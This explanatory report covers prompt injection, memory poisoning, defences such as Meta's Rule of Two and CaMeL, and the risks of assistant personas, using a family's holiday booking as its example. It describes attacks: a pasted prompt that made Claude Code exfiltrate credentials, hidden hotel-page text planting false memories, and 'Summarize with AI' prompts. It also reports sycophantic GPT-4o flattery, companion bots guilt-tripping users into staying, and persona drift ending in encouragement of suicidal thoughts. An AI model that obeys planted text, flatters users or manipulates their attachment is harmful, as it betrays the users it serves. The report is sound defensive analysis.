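| Unsupervised action | It researches freely and prepares bookings, but the parent confirms each action | It can't rebook a cancelled flight while the parent is asleep |

Restricting an assistant's inputs to trusted senders gives less protection than it seems to. Someone may have broken into a trusted sender's account, or a trusted sender, such as a school, could unknowingly forward a hostile message.

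Meta recommends the design in the last row for a hypothetical travel assistant. A person confirms every reservation or deposit, and the assistant may open only web addresses it received from trusted sources, never ones it composed. The address restriction matters because opening a page also sends information. A fooled assistant could put a passport number into the address of an attacker's website, and the attacker would receive it as soon as the assistant tried to load the page.

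An agent can also change its combination of properties during a session. The family's assistant could begin by browsing hotels without any private data. It would then permanently switch off its outside communication, open the calendar and check the shortlist for clashes. The model might have read hostile text in a listing, but it could no longer send the calendar anywhere. The parent would make the booking or approve it.

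Handing the shortlist to a new session wouldn't remove the danger by itself, because a hotel's description can carry the injection into that session. Anthropic notes that a separate agent can isolate untrusted content by returning structured facts, such as a price and a date, instead of raw text. But it warns against trusting those facts merely because they came from one of the provider's own agents.

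Muse, which Meta launched less than a year after publishing the rule, normally has all three properties. It takes some authorised actions without asking, so whether it satisfies the rule depends on what counts as a reliable check. Sentinel alone probably shouldn't count as one, because it checks what the parent has permitted, not whether the parent wanted a particular email. The models that inspect Muse's inputs might detect the injection, but the rule was needed because such detectors are imperfect.

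Meta acknowledges a weakness in user approval, which is that a user may confirm a warning blindly. It also accepts that the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as a background process where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. Much of what Muse and Dots do fits that description. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta still recommends human confirmation before irreversible actions with its newer Muse Wonder models.

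The rule seems most useful for deciding when to interrupt the user with a prompt. A message to the hotel needs less scrutiny if the assistant has read nothing from strangers than if it has just read 40 reviews.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Another approach lets an assistant keep all three properties but controls how information moves between them. The best-known example is CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 design, in which one model plans and another reads.

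For the family trip, a simplified plan might look like this:

```
dates     = extract(search_mail("term dates"), "spring holiday dates")
hotel     = extract(search_hotels("seaside", dates), "best room under $4,000")
book(hotel, dates)
passports = read_file("passport details")
send_mail(to=hotel.email, text=passports)
```

CaMeL would handle the request in five steps.

1. The planning model reads the parent's request and writes the program. It hasn't seen any email or hotel listing.
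2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. Wherever the program says "extract", the interpreter gives the outside text to the reading model. This model has no tools and can only return the item that the program asked for.
4. The interpreter stores each item with labels recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares those labels with a security policy and blocks the call if they don't comply.

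Suppose the hotel listing contains an instruction to forward the parent's bank statements. The reading model may treat this as a genuine request, but it can't send anything, and the planning model never receives the instruction. The program has no step that opens the bank statements, and the listing can't add one.

An attacker could instead leave the program unchanged and corrupt a value it uses. The plan already sends passport details to the hotel, so a fraudulent listing only needs to supply the attacker's email address. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains that CaMeL added the labels because separating the two models doesn't prevent this. The label on the passport details lists who may read them. The address came from an untrusted web page and isn't on that list, so the interpreter blocks the email.

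*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL wraps around an existing model without changing it, so a company can use it with a model it can't retrain.

However, the labels record only where an address came from, not whether the hotel is honest. A genuine hotel's address also comes from a web page, so the policy blocks that booking too until someone makes an exception. Presumably the parent would do this through one more approval prompt. It could at least be a good prompt, because the software can state exactly which details would go to which address and where it found that address.

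CaMeL also does little about false information. A fraudulent listing can advertise a $900 room overlooking the sea, and the reading model will return it as the best offer. The program then runs as planned and books the wrong hotel, though a spending limit would cap the loss.

The design is most limiting for requests whose steps depend on what the assistant reads. "Deal with whatever the school needs before we go" is an ordinary request for a personal assistant, but the planning model can't write the steps without the contents of the school's email, which the design prevents it from reading. As with MiniScope, when a Dot acts without a request, the planner has nothing on which to base a plan.

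*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. This is likely for tasks such as the holiday booking, where a good planner can prepare for a full hotel or a missing price. It's less likely for the school's email, because a model can't work out what is in a message it hasn't read, however well it plans.

The interpreter can also have gaps. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some features of Python, including the way an error changes which part of a program runs next, make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. If a program stops only when a private value has a certain property, anyone who can see that it stopped learns something about the value through a covert channel of the kind Lampson described.

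*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists CaMeL among the deterministic controls. It suggests combining such controls with detectors, because on their own they may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness. A consumer assistant might sensibly use a CaMeL-like plan for payments and identity documents, where the steps are predictable, and let the model choose its steps as it goes when it is only reading and summarising.

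### When the user delivers the attack

All these defences treat the user's own words as trustworthy, so an attacker can get around them by persuading the user to enter a prompt the attacker wrote. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt with a casual request to run it. The employee pasted it into Claude Code, which sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs.

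The 96% success rate is consistent with the 0.1% in Gray Swan's benchmark because the benchmark's attacks arrive in untrusted material, whereas this one arrived as the user's request. Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing. The 99.99% that OpenAI reports for direct injections isn't very reassuring here either. That test appears to measure whether a user's message can override higher-priority instructions, and a pasted request to send a file may not conflict with any.

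Newer models haven't clearly fixed prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on all its prompt injection tests. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model became worse at resisting hostile text that people paste in themselves. Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* includes pasted text among the differences from Opus 5 that developers should plan for.

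Consumers probably face this risk more often than Anthropic's engineers do, because people readily share prompts that have worked for them. A parent might copy a 30-line prompt for finding cheap family holidays from a forum without reading all of it. If line 22 tells the assistant to send last year's booking confirmations to a "price-matching service", CaMeL's planning model would treat that step as the parent's own request and write it into the program. An approval request might catch it if the parent reads the request carefully.

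The limits that still work are those that apply regardless of who gave the instruction, such as the egress control and file limits that could have protected the employee's credentials. For the family, the equivalents are a mail permission that covers only the school and the chosen hotel, a single-use card number, and a block on the assistant opening the folder of passport scans.

The attack text can also spread after someone has discovered it. When Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on Slack, their workplace chat, a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string of characters to the discussion to detect whether an agent had picked up the prompt. A parent who posts a suspicious prompt in a school group chat to warn others could expose the other members' assistants in the same way.

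A provider's software could label pasted text as outside material, which would make the model less likely to follow instructions in it. But the parent pasted the holiday prompt because they wanted the assistant to follow it.

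## Memory that lasts between conversations

An attack normally stops influencing an assistant when the session closes, because the next session starts with new text. Memory carries some of the old text into later sessions. If the pasted holiday prompt also included an instruction to remember the "price-matching service" as trustworthy, that instruction could affect every later trip.

### How product memory works

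In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model itself chooses what to remember and saves it by calling a tool, as it would to search a user's email, according to *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026). Other systems, such as the open-source software Mem0, use a separate program that follows the conversation and picks out what to keep.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four events that lead an assistant to save something:

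- Text in the session tells the assistant to remember a fact.
- The provider's standing instructions tell the model to save whatever seems relevant or important.
- The conversation ends or grows too long, and the software condenses it into a summary.
- The assistant finishes a task and writes down the steps as a procedure for next time.

The user need not ask for any of these. Even an explicit "remember this" may come from a web page.

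Systems also differ in how they retrieve memories. ChatGPT puts every saved memory into the new session, while Mem0 looks for the memories closest in meaning to the user's request. In another method, which Pulipaka and colleagues compare to Claude's use of conversation summaries, a second model chooses the relevant memories. The model that receives the memories generally treats them as trusted background. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where a memory came from, so a sentence from a hotel's website can return months later as a fact about the user.

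Closing a claude.ai code container deletes its files, along with anything malicious in them. Persistent memory lacks this safeguard. Anthropic warns that a prompt injection that reaches saved memory, a connected folder or the stored state of a scheduled agent will load again each time the agent starts.

### Planting a false memory

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or hostile content into an assistant's memory so that it affects later sessions. Early studies often assumed that the attacker could access the memory store or use the victim's account. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) call this assumption impractical in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. In more recent experiments, the attacker controls only a document or web page that the assistant will read.

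Pulipaka and colleagues built 700 such cases, each pairing an ordinary document, such as a news article or legal filing, with a false memory to plant. In 500 cases, the memory was about the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should behave in conversation. The other 200 were about actions, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. One model wrote the hidden text, and another criticised its failures until the text worked on many documents.

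To test the effect, the researchers mixed false memories with harmless ones and started a new conversation without the document. The table shows results for four of the six models, each of which wrote its own memories. The last two columns cover later requests on a related subject and count only cases where the model received the false memory.

| Model | Saved a false preference | Saved a false instruction about actions | Later followed the preference | Later followed the instruction |
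|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the hardest model to plant a false instruction in, but it followed most of the false instructions it retrieved from memory. Even a model that usually rejects false instructions from web pages may be more likely to follow them when they come from its own notes.

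The attack has to succeed at three stages, so its overall success rate is roughly the product of the rates at each stage. GPT-5.5 saved a false preference 99.8% of the time, the software retrieved it for 92% of related requests, and the model then followed it 54% of the time, which gives an overall rate of about 50%. If the false preference concerned hotels, it would affect about half of the parent's later hotel searches. Unrelated requests are much safer, because the software retrieved false memories for only 3–18% of them.

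These rates are for a highly refined attack. A cruder one, which hid the instruction in a fake user review, planted a false preference in only 4.2% of cases on GPT-5.5 and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 62.4% on Gemini. A provider can also reduce the risk by changing the product's software, without retraining the model. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude or Gemini.

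The refined attack also worked in 24 of 25 attempts on each of the live ChatGPT and Claude websites. The researchers chose these attempts from attacks that had already succeeded, so the results confirm that real products were vulnerable but don't show how often a new attack would work. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

OpenClaw and a similar agent, Hermes, did no better in tests by Dash and colleagues, whose attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average. Agents that saved and retrieved memories more aggressively were easier to exploit. This is a problem for consumer products, because an assistant that remembers a friend's dietary restrictions after one mention will probably also be quick to save a hotel's false claim.

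### How long a planted memory keeps working

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed hostile text through 155 sequences of up to 60 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They planted the text once, usually in a tool result during the first task, then let the assistant carry on with ordinary work. They tested five memory systems, each of which saved and retrieved notes differently.

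In tests using GPT-5.6 Luna and only one kind of task, simple hostile text changed the assistant's behaviour in 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. Text that an AI had tailored to the memory system changed it in 9–46%.

Assistants were harder to poison when their memory already held many conversations. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 48 harmless conversations into memory and used a mix of task types, the planted text affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. Every system had a lower rate than it did with the same mix of tasks and an empty memory, mainly because the planted text had to compete with more stored text at retrieval. People who have just installed an assistant may therefore be the most exposed.

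Even a low rate per task can eventually affect many users. Under the most vulnerable system, Memora, the planted text took effect at least once in 45% of the sequences, even with the harmless history. In mixed sequences without that history, the influence faded over time for four systems, but under Letta it stayed at about 15% of tasks even more than 30 sessions later. Letta keeps a core memory that it supplies in every session. ChatGPT loads every saved memory, which might make a planted one similarly persistent.

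### Companies that plant recommendations

Ordinary businesses already try to do this. In February, Microsoft (2026) described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with a request for a summary, the prompt includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Like the pasted holiday prompt, it reaches the assistant as the user's own message.

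Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in links people had received by email. The companies were all real businesses, in fields including health, finance, legal services and food, and one sold security products. Free tools let any website add such a button. The most aggressive prompts were written to save whole paragraphs of advertising.

Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many succeeded. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours previously reported in its Copilot assistant no longer worked. The count may also be too low, because a search of email links would miss any button that people found while browsing. There is good evidence that companies want to plant recommendations, but much weaker evidence that many people's assistants now hold one.

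Dash and colleagues cite earlier reports, from 2025, of attacks on memory involving Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock, a service for building AI products.

### From a hotel's web page to a later booking

Suppose in February the parent asks the assistant to compare seaside hotels for the spring holiday. The page for the invented Pier Hotel contains hidden text stating that the user prefers the Pier Hotel for family trips. The assistant recommends a different hotel and the parent books it, so nothing seems wrong. When the session ends, the software summarises it and saves the Pier Hotel preference along with the parent's real preferences.

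In August the parent asks for a hotel for the autumn break. The software retrieves the false preference because it is close in meaning to the request. The session now contains "Prefers the Pier Hotel for family trips" next to "Younger child gets carsick", and nothing shows that a stranger wrote the first line. The assistant puts the Pier Hotel at the top of its list and says it suits the family's preferences. The room costs $300 more than a similar one nearby but is within the budget, and the parent approves it.

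Most of the safeguards from earlier sections would not stop this. The payment goes to a real hotel and stays under the card limit. Meta's Rule of Two applies to one session at a time, so an August session that reads only trusted sources could still contain what a stranger wrote in February. CaMeL keeps hotel listings away from its planning model, but if the product gives that model the user's memories, the hotel's text reaches it anyway.

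A biased recommendation is a fairly mild result. If the planted memory had been "always send a copy of booking confirmations to this address", the family might leak its travel dates for years. Action limits would help more in that case, because sending mail to a new address can trigger an approval prompt.

### The Muse chats that strangers could find

True information can also do harm if it reaches the wrong people. In October 2026, the security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 addresses of pages that Muse users had created to share conversations, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026). Anyone with a page's address could open it, generally without an account.

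Many services share documents this way and rely on a random code in the address that nobody could guess. Muse's codes were long enough, but Meta put them, along with the conversation's title, in the hostname, the part of the address that identifies the server. Before a browser opens a page, it looks up the hostname in the internet's directory, the domain name system (DNS). The rest of the address doesn't appear in the lookup. Some companies record these lookups and sell access to them, so opening a shared page could leave both the code and the title in a searchable database. The researchers wrote that collecting the links "took one query," as quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information*.

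The page titles alone could be revealing. Slashdot's *Meta Muse Exposes Users' Personal, Business Secrets When They Share Conversations* (2026) gives a simplified example that begins "loan-application-draft". Claroc opened a few hundred pages and found most unremarkable, but others included a small-business owner's loan application, a property investor's income and mortgages, and a calendar of employees' holidays.

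Users had chosen to create every link, though some reports made it sound as if Muse had published private chats by itself. Claroc didn't ask the users whom they had meant to reach. It found no evidence of misuse but couldn't rule out that someone else had found the links. Claroc told Meta on 8 October, and Meta had paused the sharing feature by the time the news broke on 20 October.

The fault was in link design, not Muse's memory, but memory can make such a leak worse. If the parent shares the holiday plan with the other grandparents, the page may contain details that the parent never typed in that conversation, such as the reason the family needs a ground-floor room. Even without a technical flaw, the assistant could disclose that reason in a message to a hotel that didn't need to know it.

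### People who never signed up

Much of what an assistant stores is about other people. Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, describes internal instructions for Muse to keep a page on each person in the user's life and update it hourly. The pages cover relationships, personal history and ways to strengthen the connection. TIME, which also reviewed internal instructions, reports in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) that some of these people don't use Muse.

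Suppose a grandmother emails the parent that she is waiting for hospital results. Muse might add this to her page and then remind the parent to call her, which could be useful. But she has no Muse account, so she has no settings where she can see, correct or delete the page. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that there is no way to opt out.

The parent already has the email and could have written the same thing in a diary, but a page that software updates every hour is far more thorough than most diaries, and it sits on a company's servers. It also makes a theft more damaging, because a thief who copies a mailbox has to search 40,000 messages, while one who copies these pages gets the summary. The instructions do not show how much Muse has recorded about anyone.

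TIME reports that Muse shares anonymised insights across its system. Removing names may not hide someone in a small group, such as a school where only one family has a particular illness. Sheasha says that each user's virtual machine is the main record of everything they put into Muse, and that Muse sends out limited data when it needs to run the model or report on its own operation.

### Recording where a memory came from

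If the software had stored "from the Pier Hotel's website, February" with the false preference, it could have avoided treating that preference as the parent's own. The software has to attach this label when it fetches the page, because a model can't reliably identify later which of several sources a statement came from. CaMeL's labels for values within one task would be a natural starting point. The approval prompt in August could then show the parent that the recommendation relies on a note from a hotel's website.

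Summaries are difficult to label because they mix sources. A summary of the February session draws on the parent's messages and a dozen hotel pages, so a careful system would have to label all of it as partly untrusted. A travel assistant would have to label almost everything it saves this way. A reasonable compromise is to save facts about the user only from the user's own messages, or to ask the user before saving one from anywhere else. This would fail for pre-filled prompts, which look like the user's own messages.

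### Separate stores and expiry dates

Keeping separate memory stores for separate purposes would limit both poisoning and disclosure. If health notes are in one store and travel notes in another, a message to a hotel can't reveal a diagnosis that the assistant never loaded. The five systems in *MemoryDojo* each kept a single memory for all kinds of work, and in four of them planted text sometimes affected tasks outside the area it was aimed at. However, some facts serve more than one purpose. The child's carsickness is a health matter, but the assistant also needs to know about it when it books a coach.

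Expiry dates limit how long a mistake can last. If the false preference expired after 90 days, a family that looks for hotels four times a year would encounter it about once. The family would also lose true preferences that it rarely uses, so expiry makes most sense for facts the user never confirmed. Any copies must keep the original expiry date, or each new summary would renew the old entry.

### Checking memories before use

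A provider can check a memory when the assistant saves it or when a later session loads it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested instructions telling models not to form memories from outside content. The best set, which an AI had refined over several rounds, cut the rate at which the six models saved false preferences to between 0% and 6.2%. All six still saved what users directly asked them to. When the attack could adapt to the defence, the rate rose to 64.6% for Kimi K2.6 and 15.2% for GPT-5.5, but stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

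Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *MemPoison* that checks made when an entry is saved also degrade sharply against less direct attacks, such as entries that become harmful only in combination. "The family trusts the Coast Guide" and "The Coast Guide says to pay deposits by bank transfer" might each pass. A check at the start of a session could examine both together, and Anthropic expects such checks to become more common. But a false entry such as "Prefers the Pier Hotel" looks exactly like a real preference, and only the parent knows it is false.

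### Editing and deleting memories

Users therefore need to be able to read what their assistant has stored. In Microsoft 365 Copilot they can view saved memories, delete individual ones or turn the feature off, and Microsoft says most assistants let people view theirs. Google's Gemini also offers temporary chats. These controls depend on people checking, and a parent who doesn't suspect anything has little reason to check. Users would probably catch more errors if the assistant showed them a memory when it affected a recommendation than if it listed memories in a settings menu.

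Deleting an entry may not delete its effects. In *MemoryDojo*, planted text often spread from the original entry into new or rewritten ones. When tailored attacks were used on one kind of task, at least one of these later copies appeared in 37–63% of the sessions in which planted text resurfaced. Deleting only the original would have left those copies in place. A provider could avoid this by recording which entries came from which, then deleting or rebuilding those that depended on the deleted entry.

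Users cannot delete some other traces. According to Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026), 40 of the exposed pages that researchers tested no longer opened after Meta paused sharing, but their addresses were still on record. Deleting a note also does not change a model that Meta has already trained on the conversation.

Even if the false preference is completely deleted, the assistant may still conclude that the family likes the Pier Hotel. The autumn booking was real, so the assistant's memory correctly records that they stayed there.

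## Persistent personas and users' attachment to them

Memory also changes how an assistant talks. An assistant that goes by the same name every day and remembers the carsick child and the grandmother's hospital results can talk to the parent like someone who knows the family. This doesn't itself expand the software's access, but it may affect how much access the parent grants.

### The user as overseer and audience

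The parent who talks to the assistant also connects the mailbox, picks the folders, sets rules to "ask" or "allow", and answers the approval prompts. A gatekeeper in the AI boxing literature only had to keep the AI in, whereas a customer wants the assistant to succeed.

The technical limits do little to restrict what Muse says to the parent. Muse's Sentinel checks requests sent to the internet, not messages on the parent's screen. Meta's models also inspect what Muse's main model writes, which might catch a crude appeal. They would have more trouble with "I could spot price rises sooner if I could see your bank account", which may be true and helpful but is also a request for more access. If the parent agrees, Muse gets that access without any of the limits failing.

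Some limits are more effective than others once a user has been persuaded. A parent won over by Muse can't easily hand over the real Gmail token, which is kept outside Muse's runtime cell, but can grant almost any permission over the Gmail account.

A persona could also make approval prompts less valuable by increasing users' trust in the assistant. In the earlier example of a $2,000 hotel booking, a prompt saved $3.40 on average when the parent had a 17% chance of noticing a mistake. If trust lowered that chance to 10%, the prompt would save $2 on average. If the parent trusted the assistant enough to turn off prompts for payments, the saving would be lost entirely.

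### The flattering GPT-4o update

A provider can accidentally make its assistant too eager to please. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

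Part of the explanation is how OpenAI trains these models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the training software scores them using a weighted mix of reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

An invented example shows how adding a thumbs-up signal can change which reply scores higher. Suppose the parent proposes an overpriced hotel. A frank reply scores 8 for quality and 3 for likely thumbs-up, while "Great choice!" scores 6 for quality and 9 for likely thumbs-up. If quality has 90% of the weight and likely thumbs-up has 10%, the frank reply scores higher, 7.5 to 6.3. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.0.

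OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment, so the thumbs-up data may be only part of the cause. It also found that a user's stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Before launch, the new version did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' approval. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to find out whether it flatters them too much, though their feedback after the full release helped expose the problem within two days.

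### What researchers have measured about attachment

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

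People who chatted for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. The link with dependence was strongest. But participants chose how long to chat, so heavy use may be a result of loneliness as much as a cause of it. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and dependence started low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

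Two of the findings are relevant to assistants that run errands. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, although the researchers measured trust only at the end and can't say which came first. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence than open-ended ones, so people may become attached even to an assistant that sticks to practical matters.

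There is evidence that companies selling companion apps for friendship or romance design their chatbots to pressure users into staying, or at least tolerate it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports how chatbots on six popular apps replied to 200 goodbyes per app, each sent after only four exchanges of messages. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, neediness or another emotional tactic to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the replies did so on the sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for mental wellness.

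The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people who had chatted with a bot for 15 minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the same types of reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds before leaving | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
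| Hints that it has one more thing to tell | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes physically holding the user back | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

Curiosity helped explain why people stayed longer after the teasing hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages but not the extra time, and enjoyment explained neither. The teasing hint was the most effective tactic, yet people who saw it were not detectably keener to leave the app than those who saw a plain goodbye. Market pressure might therefore discourage companies from making chatbots that cling to users, but not ones that tease them.

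Familiarity did not matter much in these experiments. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15, though both are very short compared with months of using an assistant that remembers the user's family.

### Whether warmth raises approval

These studies measured loneliness, dependence and time spent. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the four outcomes that OpenAI and MIT registered in advance, and none of them covers what people would let a chatbot do. The claim that a likeable persona leads people to grant looser permissions is therefore an inference.

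Attachment to a persona may plausibly make users more willing to grant an assistant permissions. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which human-like agents led people to disclose more data, trust the agent more and comply with it more often. Granting a permission similarly involves sharing data or agreeing to a request. Still, staying 82 seconds longer with a chatbot carries almost no risk, and people may be much more careful with a bank account.

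Growing trust can also be justified. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, which looks more like skill than attachment. A parent whose assistant has made 50 correct bookings has good reason to check the next one less closely. Trust is more worrying when it grows because the assistant is pleasant, regardless of its record.

Researchers could use Yan's scripted day to test whether an assistant's persona affects how much overreach users approve. They could keep the actions the same, give half the participants a warm assistant with a name and the other half an anonymous one, and compare the two groups. They would need to run the experiment over several weeks to measure the effect of familiarity.

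### The case for a persona

Providers have good reasons to give an assistant a character. A parent who would never open a settings page can tell a named assistant what to do in ordinary words, and a consistent manner makes its replies easier to interpret. The benefits can go beyond convenience. Some autistic users relied on GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and organise what they wanted to say, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, which cites Forbes.

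Removing the warmth wouldn't necessarily make a product safer either. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who used either the neutral or the expressive voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, for a given amount of use. With heavy use, that advantage disappeared, and people with the neutral voice socialised less and used the assistant more compulsively than those with text. The neutral voice was also more likely than the expressive one to fail to offer support.

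A stable character helps oversight in one respect, because people who know it well notice when it changes. In September 2025, GPT-4o users discovered that ChatGPT was sending some emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which model they had selected. OpenAI then confirmed this and described it as a safety measure.

### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users on the same day. Users protested within hours, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and some did both. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

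*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that theories of attachment support reading the protests as grief rather than as a rational assessment of lost capability. This fits some posts but leaves out the people whose working methods suddenly stopped working. Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest, though the data show only that the two were correlated. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, and people on social media write for an audience.

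The second time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it gave about two weeks' notice, on 29 January 2026, and the removal on 13 February was permanent. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A week before the notice, OpenAI had made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to its release notes. A petition disputed the 0.1% figure, pointing out that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o.

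*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28% said nothing else could adequately replace it. A language model sorted the posts, so these shares are approximate. The campaign was still going in October, when 量子位 counted 23,930 signatures on its main petition, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision again.

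### Withdrawing a model that people like

OpenAI undid the flattering update in about a day, but took about six months to retire GPT-4o after first trying to. The obvious difference is that the April rollback left users with an assistant of the same name and much the same character. Users' attachment doesn't disable any controls, so a provider that discovers a dangerous fault in a popular model can still switch it off. But the provider should expect anger and cancelled subscriptions, which might tempt it to wait when the evidence of danger is uncertain.

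VentureBeat relays a stronger claim, that GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people that it led them to resist its retirement. Nothing in the posts shows that the model aimed at this, and users could have resisted without any such aim, because training on approval produces models that people like and therefore defend. The protests are weak evidence even for this explanation, since many posts were about choice and fairness.

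A retired model may also still be running. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, reports that companies almost never delete retired models and keep some running behind the scenes. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI, and developers could still use versions of it through OpenAI's programming interface. A provider withdrawing a model over a safety fault would have to cut off each of these forms of access.

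Providers can make withdrawal less painful. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases for as long as the company exists. It also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. Archiving a model leaves the provider in control of it, but some GPT-4o campaigners want OpenAI to publish the weights, after which nobody could withdraw the model or enforce safeguards on it.

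Another option is to keep the persona and replace the model underneath. A Dot called Kicker could run on a new model with the same cloud, voice and memories. This would avoid much of the grief, but Kicker would also keep every permission its owner granted based on the old model's record. A cautious provider could ask the owner to reconfirm the riskiest standing permissions whenever it changes the model.

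### Persona drift in long conversations

A model may drift from its assigned persona even when the persona shown on screen stays the same. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure such drift in three openly available models. They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. They then subtracted the average activations for these characters from the average for the model's normal behaviour, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how closely it is keeping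 to its normal behaviour.

They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the users. The models stayed close to their normal character when helping with code or writing, but drifted well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

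Drift was moderately correlated with harmful answers. The user's latest message predicted the model's position much better than it predicted the change in position since the previous reply. For the family's assistant, this suggests that a talk about the grandmother's illness is riskier than an hour of comparing hotels, and that returning to a practical task may reverse the drift.

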